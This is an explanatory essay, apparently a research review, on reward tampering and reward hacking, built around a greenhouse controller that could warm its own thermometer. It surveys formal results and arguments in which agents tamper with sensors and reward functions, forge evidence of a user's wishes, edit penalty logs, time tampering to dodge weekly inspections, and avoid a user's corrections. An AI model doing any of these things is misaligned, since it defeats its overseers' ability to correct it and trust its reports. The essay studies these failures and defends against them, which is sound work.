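This is a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning no method does well without some assumption about the problem. No learner can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst learner.

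The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards across the two add up to the number of steps. Over 100 steps, an agent that earns 60 in one world earns 40 in the other. If the best policy in each world earns 100, the agent's worst-case regret is at least 50.

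This result is less discouraging for thermometers than it sounds, because people who install them don't have to allow for every conceivable error. The paper then assumes that designers have made some states safe from corruption and that at most k of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. It also assumes an easy environment, with no traps and many states that have high true reward. Even so, in some such environments the agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that limit is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

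The same bound holds for an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. If the agent can't learn which states are corrupt, it prefers whichever reading is the best evidence of a high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state. A controller that aimed at the real air temperature could fail the same way if the sensor were its only evidence.

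An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the robot's only information about the value of showering comes from the sensor that the shower has short-circuited. The paper therefore considers decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

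With decoupled feedback, some policy can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2k different states, where k is the maximum number of corrupt states. The second option works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt and the agent observes the reward of the lamp-lit greenhouse from five states, at least three of those observations will be correct. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero.

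A finite number of steps can still take a long time. In the proof, the agent moves at random. With ten states, two actions and at most three expected steps to get from any state to any other, the upper bound is 768,000 steps, or about 88 years at one step an hour. A sensible search could be much quicker.

The result also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. This holds for a short circuit or a lamp beside a sensor. The grower can review last night's camera footage in her office, out of reach of the lamps. But if the controller can edit the footage, it can corrupt the evidence about every night, and a majority vote among the edited recordings won't help.

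For agents without such feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and the paper's easy conditions hold, the average regret is at most about 0.06. A grower could have the controller choose at random among many settings that all seem to keep the air near 21. The protection depends on few of those settings producing false readings, and an agent with more ways to reach the sensor will have more settings that do.

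### The greenhouse as a causal diagram

Both of these models put the opportunity to falsify a reading into the environment by hand. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find such opportunities. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the reward and a circle for anything else, and an arrow means that one thing can affect another. For the greenhouse, three paths run from the controller's action to its reward:

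action → air temperature → reading → reward

action → sensor's own temperature → reading → reward

action → reward function → reward

The grower wants the controller to use only the path through the air. The path through the sensor's own temperature represents input tampering. In the path through the reward function, the controller rewrites the rule that turns readings into rewards.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In a diagram, the agent can have such a goal only for something on a path of arrows from its decision to its reward. If the controller operates only a heating valve, and the sensor has a shield that responds only to the air, there is no arrow from the action to the sensor's own temperature. The diagram then rules out any incentive to heat the sensor separately from the air.

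An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing may affect another, so the diagram can't prove that an incentive exists. If the lamps are too weak to move the reading, the path is there but the controller gains nothing by using it. This is why Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. The grower still needs to know the costs and the physics to find out whether the controller has that goal.

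The diagram also shows that a grower who takes the common precaution of installing a separate sensor just for the reward strengthens the incentive to tamper. If the controller and the reward function share one sensor, heating it deprives the controller of information it needs to run the vents, so the controller has some reason to keep the reading accurate. A separate sensor removes that reason because the controller can heat it without losing that information.

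Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant could gain reward by influencing its reward function, which changes when the user complains. Everitt and colleagues study a similar problem in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on special tiles that let it change the function directly.

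The best agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates the future. A standard agent, which adds up whatever rewards it will receive, sets its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and accounts for how a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores that effect neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

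These are deductions about ideal agents, and they depend on assumptions such as the reward function having no direct effect on the rest of the world. They suggest that a fitness assistant of the second type would try to prevent complaints, while one of the last type would have no reason to. But neither way of evaluating the future stops an agent from warming the thermometer, because a warm sensor also raises the reward under the current function. Everitt and colleagues propose a separate remedy for that, which is to define the reward over the agent's beliefs about the world.

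### Which event was the reward about?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that, unlike the person drawing a diagram, has to learn from experience how the reward works. The paper argues that such an agent can never fully separate a message from what the message is about. If its designers send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent sees has also been sent.

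The greenhouse controller might consider two hypotheses, that reward comes from air at 21 degrees or that it comes from a stored reading of 21. On an ordinary night, both predict the same rewards. The controller can test which is right by warming the sensor while the air is cold. If the reward still arrives, the first hypothesis is wrong.

Michael Cohen explains the paper's six assumptions, and how each might fail, in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

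| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | In the greenhouse | How it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of the reading hypothesis | It earns reward without modelling where reward comes from |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning | It sees the point of a test | Its designers make it pessimistic or keep it close to imitating people |
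| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the reading hypothesis | It takes that hypothesis seriously | It has only ever known a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| 4. A test is possible, and cheap under both hypotheses | It needs only a little lamplight | It cares only about the near future |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | It finds some way to fool the sensor | Physical containment rules the attack out |
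| 6. It can probably beat a weaker agent at any game it is possible to win | It stops the grower from repairing the sensor | Agents never become that capable |

The prediction that a controller will try to hack its reading depends mostly on assumptions 2, 3 and 4, which together lead it to run the test. If the test forfeits an hour's full reward of 1 and a working hack gains 0.25 an hour, the hack would be worth about 2,190 over a year. The test is then worth running even if the controller gives the reading hypothesis only one chance in 2,000. A controller that plans three hours ahead could gain at most 0.75, so it would never run the test.

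Assumption 5 is a general presumption that some attack exists. It matters for an agent in a sealed room, but it is unnecessary in the grower's case because sunlight and lamps already make unshielded sensors read high. Assumption 6 is necessary only for Cohen's much larger conclusion that an advanced agent would cause everyone to die to secure its reward.

In the essay, Cohen considers assumptions 2, 3 and 4 the most likely to fail for a substantial share of agents. His estimates, which he deliberately biases towards optimism, give only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without precautions would violate at least one of the six assumptions. These are one person's judgements and are not based on data.

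### Reward is not the optimization target

The relocation argument assumes that the agent maximises the signal. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent does so by definition, as does the standard agent in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that training a network with reward need not produce a network that seeks reward.

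Turner bases his argument on what reward does during training. In policy-gradient methods, which are among the most common, reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The AI may later learn that the button changes its network, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want the button pressed.

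Similarly, a greenhouse controller that has only ever earned reward by opening the heating valve might be able to predict that a lamp would fool the sensor and still have no tendency to switch the lamp on. If Turner is right, training a system on a reward signal isn't enough to conclude that it will plan to tamper with the sensor. We would also need a reason to think the system has a goal of increasing that signal.

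But Turner's argument leaves open tampering that the agent stumbles on. Let p be the probability that the controller warms the sensor in a given hour, and suppose it otherwise heats the air. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each hour of training changes the log-odds of warming the sensor, on average, in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (0.95 − 0.7)

The last bracket is the difference between the two rewards. When both it and p are positive, training makes the controller more likely to warm the sensor. This happens even if the controller has no concept of reward or of a sensor. If p is zero, the expression is zero and the controller never learns to warm the sensor.

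Exploration therefore plays the role that planning played in Cohen's argument. At p = 0.001, the push towards the lamp is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5, so training may end before the controller learns the habit. But a greenhouse controller has other reasons to switch on lamps, because plants need light, so it will soon warm the sensor by accident on a cold evening and be rewarded for it.

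The controller is less likely to discover by accident how to tamper with the stored reading than with the sensor. It might have to log in to a server, locate the right file and overwrite it, with no reward until the end. If an attack takes five steps and the controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying each step, it will complete the whole sequence once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Turner's objection is therefore more reassuring about the data store than about the sensor, though less so for an agent built on a language model, which may already know how to log in to a server.

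Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. He imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must form theories about what produces reward in each game and test them. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere and would discover that it works there too.

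People mostly don't spend their lives seeking the brain's own reward signal, and Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope had treated this as evidence about reinforcement learning. Cohen also disputes this comparison, arguing that people are not pure reinforcement learners because they have many innate drives, including sexual attraction that appears before any experience could have rewarded it.

The video-game argument shows that a versatile agent needs to be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that it will use this ability to tamper with its own thermometer. As Byrnes pointed out, a person can understand exactly how a drug would affect them and still decline it. Cohen's answer depends on the agent finding out that the strategy earns reward outside the games, which again requires exploration.

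For a long time, there was little direct evidence about planned tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes empirical demonstrations as limited and names reward hacking as the closest existing work. One of its examples is a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped it. Trial and error can explain this, since the gripper only needed to stray into that position during training and earn reward there.

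### When the weak point moves to the sensor

An agent can exploit the sensor only if its actions can affect the reading other than by changing the quantity itself. This condition is hard to avoid when the objective is based on preferences, because the rater has to look at the agent's answer. Whether a thermometer meets it depends on which devices the controller operates and where the grower has hung the sensor.

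Falsifying the reading must also bring the agent more reward than doing the task, after accounting for the effort and resources each requires. A more capable agent may find easier ways to falsify the reading, but it may also get better at heating the air, so greater capability doesn't always make tampering the better option. The agent must also discover how to tamper, which a planner can do through a model of its sensor, while a simpler learner has to try tampering at least once.

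Finally, the hack works only if nothing corrects the agent in time. Suppose a grower who catches the controller warming its sensor takes away 50 units of reward. If the chance of catching it is 1% in any hour, the expected penalty is 0.5 an hour. That lowers the expected reward for warming the sensor from 0.95 an hour to 0.45, so heating the air, at 0.7, becomes the better choice. If the grower checks only on Monday mornings, a controller that can predict the visit can heat the air on Mondays and the sensor for the rest of the week.

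The penalty also has to reach the controller as part of its reward. If the grower enters it in a log that the controller can edit, the log becomes one more reading to protect.

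## Can an objective refer to the world itself instead of a reading?

The argument that grounding only moves reward hacking to the sensor assumes that the controller maximises a number computed from its readings. The strongest reply is that the objective could instead depend on the air temperature implied by the controller's model of the greenhouse, with the thermometer used only as evidence. Warming the sensor while the air stayed cold would then not help the controller meet its objective, because its model would account for why the sensor is warm.

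*Environmental goals*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, uses that name for objectives that refer to the world itself instead of a reading. Its example is an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. The agent has a camera pointed at the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as only a real apricot brings the reward, an agent pursuing the reward will act the same as one pursuing the apricot. Their behavior can differ once the agent can easily make fakes that fool the person, or take control of the button.

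The entry turns this into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the entry was written. Early in training, the agent can do so little that only real apricots bring reward. Later it can do more, including getting the same reward in easier ways. Current methods would probably produce an agent that switches to those easier ways, while a solution would produce one that uses its new abilities to supply more apricots. The problem also rules out any sensor the agent can never interfere with, because an agent that had only learned to pursue that sensor's output would look like a success.

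Developers could train the agent not to tamper, using an extra signal that flags fake rewards in the early stages, or they could try to make its objective refer to the cause of its readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in the entry that the first approach is easier to try, but he is more hopeful about the second if someone else interferes with the readings. If a worker leaves a lamp against the greenhouse sensor, a controller trained only not to do this itself has no reason to respond. A controller whose objective is warm air would discount the reading and turn up the heating.

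### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out an early formal version as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His agent first infers a model of its environment from what it has done and seen. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and the sum runs over every history z of hidden states that the model allows. If an hour is worth 1 when the air is at 21 degrees and 0 otherwise, the sum for that hour is the probability, given h, that the air is at 21 degrees.

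The history has to include the agent's own actions. Suppose the heating is off on a cold night, and the controller assigns a 5% probability to the air being warm before it reads the thermometer. With the lamp off, a reading of 21 has a 90% chance if the air is warm and a 1% chance if it is cold, so that reading raises the probability of warm air to about 83%. With the lamp shining on the sensor, the reading has a 90% chance whether the air is warm or cold, so the probability stays at 5%.

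Hibbard's example has three hidden on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations with values it chooses, but this adds nothing to its score and loses information. Under these rules, an agent that keeps observing always knows the third variable, while one that had overwritten its observations for a hundred steps would guess correctly only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its observations.

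He acknowledges that examples aren't a proof for agents in general. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the world being unpredictable. A controller that could predict the air temperature perfectly would have no reason to protect its sensor, although it wouldn't gain by fooling the sensor either.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for any utility function that depends only on the state of the world, not on the agent's observations of it. It also describes a subtler failure, in which an agent that is unsure of its utility function shifts the evidence to favour a function that is easier to satisfy.

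This failure is a risk for the value learner that Dewey (2011) proposed in *Learning what to value*. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this agent as assigning probabilities to many possible utility functions and updating them from experience. It judges each possible future using the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. Suppose the controller thinks the grower is equally likely to want 21 degrees or 15, and that after fuel costs it can score 0.7 an hour if she wants 21 and 0.9 if she wants 15. If it reads her note, it expects to score 0.8. If it can replace the note with a forged one specifying 15 degrees, and its updating rule accepts the forgery, it expects 0.9. Every temperature reading stays accurate, but the controller has corrupted the evidence about which temperature she wanted.

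Everitt and colleagues recommend making the learning process "uninfluenceable", which means that its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. A controller that accounts for having written the note itself would learn nothing about the grower from it. But her true wishes never appear in the data, so the controller can't learn how her notes relate to them, and the designers have to specify the relationship.

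### Judging a plan by the present reward function

A controller that values warm air might still rewrite its reward function. Current-reward-function optimisation removes the incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can change their own code. In the greenhouse it works like this:

1. At hour k, the controller takes the reward function it has now.
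2. For each plan, it predicts the hours that would follow, including any change the plan makes to the reward function.
3. It scores every predicted hour with the function from hour k, even if the plan would have installed a different one by then.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again an hour later with whatever function is in force.

An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the predicted state of the greenhouse at hour t and Θ_t is the reward function installed by then. This agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it scores every predicted state with the reward function installed by hour k.

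Everitt and colleagues suggest protecting the sensor as well by combining this with Hibbard's idea, so that the function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as its input. The table compares the reward that three controllers expect per hour on a cold night, after deducting 0.3 for heating the air and 0.05 for the lamp, as before. It assumes each controller correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

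| Plan | Ordinary agent | Present function, applied to the reading | Present function, applied to the inferred air temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat the air | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Warm the sensor | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Rewrite the function to pay 1 always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, warming the sensor scores lower than doing nothing, because the controller predicts that the air will be cold, scores that at 0 and still subtracts the penalty for using the lamp. The scores would be the same even if the sensor were easy to tamper with, so this safeguard doesn't weaken as the controller becomes more capable. Everitt and colleagues see this as the main advantage of such designs, because they don't expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward process indefinitely.

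The result may not hold if other agents can see the reward function, because the controller may then have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The controller might also alter its own model so that it believes the air is warm. Scoring plans with the present model prevents this, but can make legitimate updates to the model harder. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account when planning may try to prevent them, including improvements that the grower wants.

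I think memory is another weak point. Hibbard's agent remembers every action it has taken, but a real controller might keep only a day's log. If the controller scores the beliefs it will hold next week, it could gain by leaving the lamp on until the log no longer shows who switched it on. To avoid this, it would have to score next week's air using the prediction it makes today.

These designs also face a practical obstacle because they assume somebody can write down what the agent maximises, and a neural network trained on rewards has no obvious place to write it. The designers would have to find how the trained model represents air temperature, then make sure the agent had learned to pursue that rather than the sensor's reading.

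### Diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines the first of these tasks. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model of the world. The entry's example is an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems easy to define, because diamond consists of carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four others.

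The designers may still not know where the diamonds are in the agent's model. AIXI, the idealised agent behind Ring and Orseau's examples, considers every program that could be producing its sense data. People can interpret a program's output, since it predicts the next bits from a webcam. But the program may represent the world in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in it. If the designers rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent would show its webcam pictures of diamonds.

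Suppose the agent can instead use only models made of atoms, with every carbon atom labelled 6. The utility function can then count the 6s bonded to four other 6s. This works until the agent sees experiments on atomic nuclei, because none of its models contain nuclei. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that imaginary computer, and would give no value to real diamonds because their carbon atoms have parts.

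A person would just conclude that carbon atoms had turned out to be six-proton nuclei with electrons around them. Arbital's entry calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. According to the entry, the problem will probably arise well before an AI discovers new physics, because a model may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Similarly, the greenhouse controller might begin with a model in which all the air has one temperature, which the grower's reward function uses. After a year of data, training replaces this model with a better one that divides the air into 200 pockets, so the reward function now refers to a variable that no longer exists. The grower meant the temperature of the pockets around the plants, but an average over all 200 might fit the old data about as well, and the controller could raise that average by heating the space under the roof.

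### The vault and the two reporters

Even if the model contains the right concept, training still has to select it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that tampering took place, and the problem is to train it to report this.

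*Core assumptions of ELK* quotes their example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The developers want to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses the model's internal state to report whether the diamond is still there. The developers can label its training cases only by looking at the evidence themselves.

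This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports what the model's internal state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator works out what a person looking at the evidence would say.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Developers' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, empty stand on camera | No | No | No | No |
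| Theft with a badly fitted screen | No | No | No | No |
| Theft with a perfect screen | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first three rows, both reporters match every label, so training does not favour the translator. Their answers differ in the fourth row, but the developers' label there is wrong, so including it would penalise the translator. With a second camera and a scale, the developers could catch more thefts, but the last row would then describe a theft that fools all three instruments. As *Some hacky ELK ideas* points out, the readings after tampering can be identical to honest ones. The predictor differs from the people only in having information about which earlier signs point to tampering.

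The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That makes the problem closely related to ontology identification. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the difficulty remains even if the AI and its developers use exactly the same variables.

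They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to its environment within a given range. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the honest agent and the simulator both score perfectly in training. A method that does not favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable during training may therefore produce either.

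Mistakes during training make things worse. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent will be the simulator. Suppose the grower labels the controller's answers using a hand-held thermometer that reads three degrees high in sunshine. On a sunny afternoon when the air is at 18 degrees, she marks "18" wrong and "21" right. A capable enough controller will learn to add three degrees when the sun is out.

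The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It covers only methods that choose between agents by their behaviour, so it doesn't rule out a method that examines a network's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues hope for such methods but don't offer one.

There is some evidence that such methods could work. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, which use a weighted sum of a network's internal activations to predict the right answer. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was false, especially in the network's middle layers. However, the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, which developers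 facing a perfect screen wouldn't know.

Friedl and colleagues point to activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and others introduced in 2025. These are language models trained to explain another model's activations. They could in principle answer a direct question about what the other model has inferred, but someone would still have to check whether the answers were true in cases where people are fooled.

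### Is temperature easier to find than what people want?

I think it is easier to make an objective refer to the actual temperature around a grower's plants than to what people would want on reflection, mainly because the grower can stage cases in which the sensor is wrong and she knows the truth. She can point a lamp at the main sensor, carry a shielded thermometer to the plants, and label the case with the second reading. A few such cases would rule out the concept "what the main sensor shows". To rule out "what the second thermometer shows", she could put that thermometer in ice and label the case with a third thermometer's reading. Staging a similar case for "what people would want on reflection" would require already knowing what that is.

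Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations favors representing something only if some possible future observation would reveal it. Because temperature affects leaf growth, humidity and the heating bill, training a model to predict all three also favors representing the air separately from the sensor. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that a robustly capable agent must have learned the true causal structure of its environment. No real controller meets that standard, but one that still works well when sunlight hits its sensor probably distinguishes the air from the sensor in some way.

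In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports from one station, whose wind gauge jams at "no wind". If the developers check its answers against a different station, its reward depends on the wind rather than on the jammed gauge. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will then stop repeating the report and infer the wind from the other measurements.

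However many instruments the grower adds, the concept "what she would conclude from all of them" will fit her labels as well as "the temperature of the air" does. For temperature, the first concept, though wrong, may be good enough. The two differ only when something distorts the readings of all the instruments, and a controller that can reach only one of them can't do that alone. For preferences, the equivalent concept is "what the raters would say", and a persuasive answer is enough to make that differ from what they would want on reflection.

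The main counterargument is that a precise definition helps only if the model represents what is being defined. Diamond is defined about as precisely as any substance, yet Arbital found no general way to locate it in a model. Language models may represent human wishes more fully than the air in a particular greenhouse, because people often write about what they want.

History gives more reason to think an objective could survive a change of concept. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was a fluid, and people kept using the same thermometers after later physicists explained it as molecular motion. This worked because they had tied the word "temperature" to its effects and not to a theory of heat. Designers could try to tie a controller's objective to effects in the same way, so that it survived a change of model. But the controller would learn of those effects only through its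 instruments, so the objective might again be "what all the instruments show".

Physics may also not settle how the old concept should be redefined. A diamond maximiser that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, still counts as carbon. Arbital treats this as partly a question of value. The grower would face a similar decision if the controller's model began to distinguish the air from the surface of the leaves, which can be several degrees warmer in sunshine. Whether she should want the air or the leaves at 21 degrees depends on what is good for the crop.

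## If the reading were perfect, could the quantity still be gamed?

Suppose the grower installs an electricity meter that cannot be corrupted and always shows what the greenhouse uses. The measurement gap is then zero, and only the target gap, f(q) − U, remains. Zare's RECLAIM supposedly has no target gap because it has no target, but a grower who wants lower bills has to choose a target, so she rewards the controller for using less electricity.

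The table gives invented figures for three ways of running the greenhouse in cold weather.

| Policy | Electricity per day | Reward | Value to the grower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat with the vents open | 100 kWh | −100 | 0.5 |
| Close the vents and draw thermal screens | 60 kWh | −60 | 0.9 |
| Switch the heating off | 10 kWh | −10 | 0 |

If an AI running a greenhouse is rewarded for saving electricity, it can earn that reward by drawing the screens, which also helps the crop. It can save more by switching off the heating, but then the crop freezes. The reward rises in both cases, and the meter is right each time. A grower who had seen only the first change would have good reason to trust the reward.

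### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this kind of failure. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect, and J₂(π) the total it can expect from the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

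In other words, the proxy ranks π strictly higher than π′, and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. In the table, π is switching off the heating and π′ is drawing the screens. The definition uses only rankings, so the grower doesn't have to put kilowatt-hours and crop value on the same scale.

The main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions with any probabilities. In a world with finitely many states and actions, every pair of reward functions is hackable on this set unless one function gives every policy the same total reward, as a constant reward does, or both functions rank all policies in exactly the same order. A function that gives every policy the same total can't rank a worse policy above a better one.

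Replacing the last row of the table with a good policy shows why the result is so strong. If the grower fits efficient lamps as well as screens, the greenhouse uses 40 kWh a day and is worth 0.95 to her. Electricity use and value now put the three policies in the same order. But the controller could also choose at random each morning, using the efficient lamps on 75% of days and heating with the vents open on the rest. It would average 55 kWh a day and a value of about 0.84. Compared with drawing the screens every day, that saves 5 kWh but loses 0.06 of value, so the pair is still hackable.

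A mixture of lamps and open vents that averaged 60 kWh would be worth 0.8, so the conflict disappears only if drawing the screens is also worth exactly 0.8. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum weighted by how often it takes each action in each state, so both totals change linearly as the controller shifts those weights. Two such totals can avoid every conflict only if one is constant or one is a rescaled version of the other.

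Random choices matter here because learning algorithms make them in order to explore. Skalse and colleagues also show that the result still holds if the agent considers only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The definition is stricter than most designers need. With efficient lamps, the policy that minimises electricity use is also the best one for the grower, and the conflict arises only on the way to it. The theorem treats this case the same as the original table, where the policy that minimises electricity use is disastrous. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, it also counts complicated behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, even though training would almost never find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

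The theorem isn't a reason to prefer human ratings to physical measurements either. It applies equally to a reward model trained on people's preferences, and Skalse and colleagues consider such models almost certainly hackable.

### Fewer policies

The result changes when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. They find it by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, so the proxy has lost some information but never prefers the worse policy. This method fails when every mixture of policies is available, because the same change will already have reversed other policies that were closer in value.

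Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, the owner can safely reward the robot for the attic and bedroom alone. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would earn more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of the reward when their total value is no greater than the value of each thing kept.

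Wrong weights can also be harmless, up to a point. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward leads the robot to choose the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

By this test, electricity use is a poor proxy for the greenhouse because it leaves out the crop, which matters far more than the bill. It becomes a good proxy if the grower wires in a frost guard that the controller can't switch off. The guard rules out the last policy in the original table, and of the remaining two, the one that uses less electricity has the better outcome. The theorem guarantees that a short list of policies has some safe proxy, but the grower still had to know that frost kills the crop to make this proxy safe.

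### A penalty on entropy

Designers could also use a physical quantity as a brake on an agent with some other goal. One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's toy examples is an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and so has no reason to avoid damage while filling it. In an online forum, one participant suggested penalising the extra energy the agent consumes or the extra entropy it creates, since destructive acts typically take a lot of energy. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do work. The agent's reward would be

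reward = task score − c × ΔS

where ΔS is the change in entropy caused by the agent and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Another participant replied that a penalty strong enough to prevent bad behaviour would also stop the agent from doing anything except rushing to put out the stars. The Sun produces more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy per second as a 40-kilowatt greenhouse heater. If c is large enough for the heater's entropy to matter, an agent able to dim the Sun would gain far more from doing so than from any cauldron, even if its entropy were measured perfectly.

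The obvious fix is to replace ΔS with the larger of ΔS and 0, so that the agent gets no credit for reducing entropy. But ΔS compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which no instrument can measure. The second participant doubted that anyone could define this baseline without relying on human judgement.

His more serious objection was that many policies rearrange the world while producing hardly any extra entropy. An email cancelling the farm's seed order takes about as much energy as an email confirming it. The agent could also use "entropy offsets", preventing entropy in one place to make up for destruction in another. The designers could try to rule these out by defining which effects are the agent's fault, but the agent would then search for gaps in that definition.

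This was a short, informal exchange, and no agent can reach the stars, but the objection about rearrangement doesn't depend on reaching them. Entropy is the wrong quantity for distinguishing a useful email from a ruinous one, even though it is among the best-defined quantities in physics.

### Effort goes to what is measured

A target gap can also open through neglect. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees with several duties concentrate on those their employer can measure. They make five assumptions:

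- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's total effort is limited.
- For agents with several tools, pairs of tools add further dimensions of quality.

They also assume that effort on each dimension has diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. If w is a dimension's true importance and r its weight in the evaluation, the agent's weight is

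λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured dimension, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

Wang and Huang use λ, a number between 0 and 1, for how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than goals it has absorbed from its designers. They prove that whenever λ is above 0, the agent puts no more effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the best allocation would, and generally less, and produces a worse result overall.

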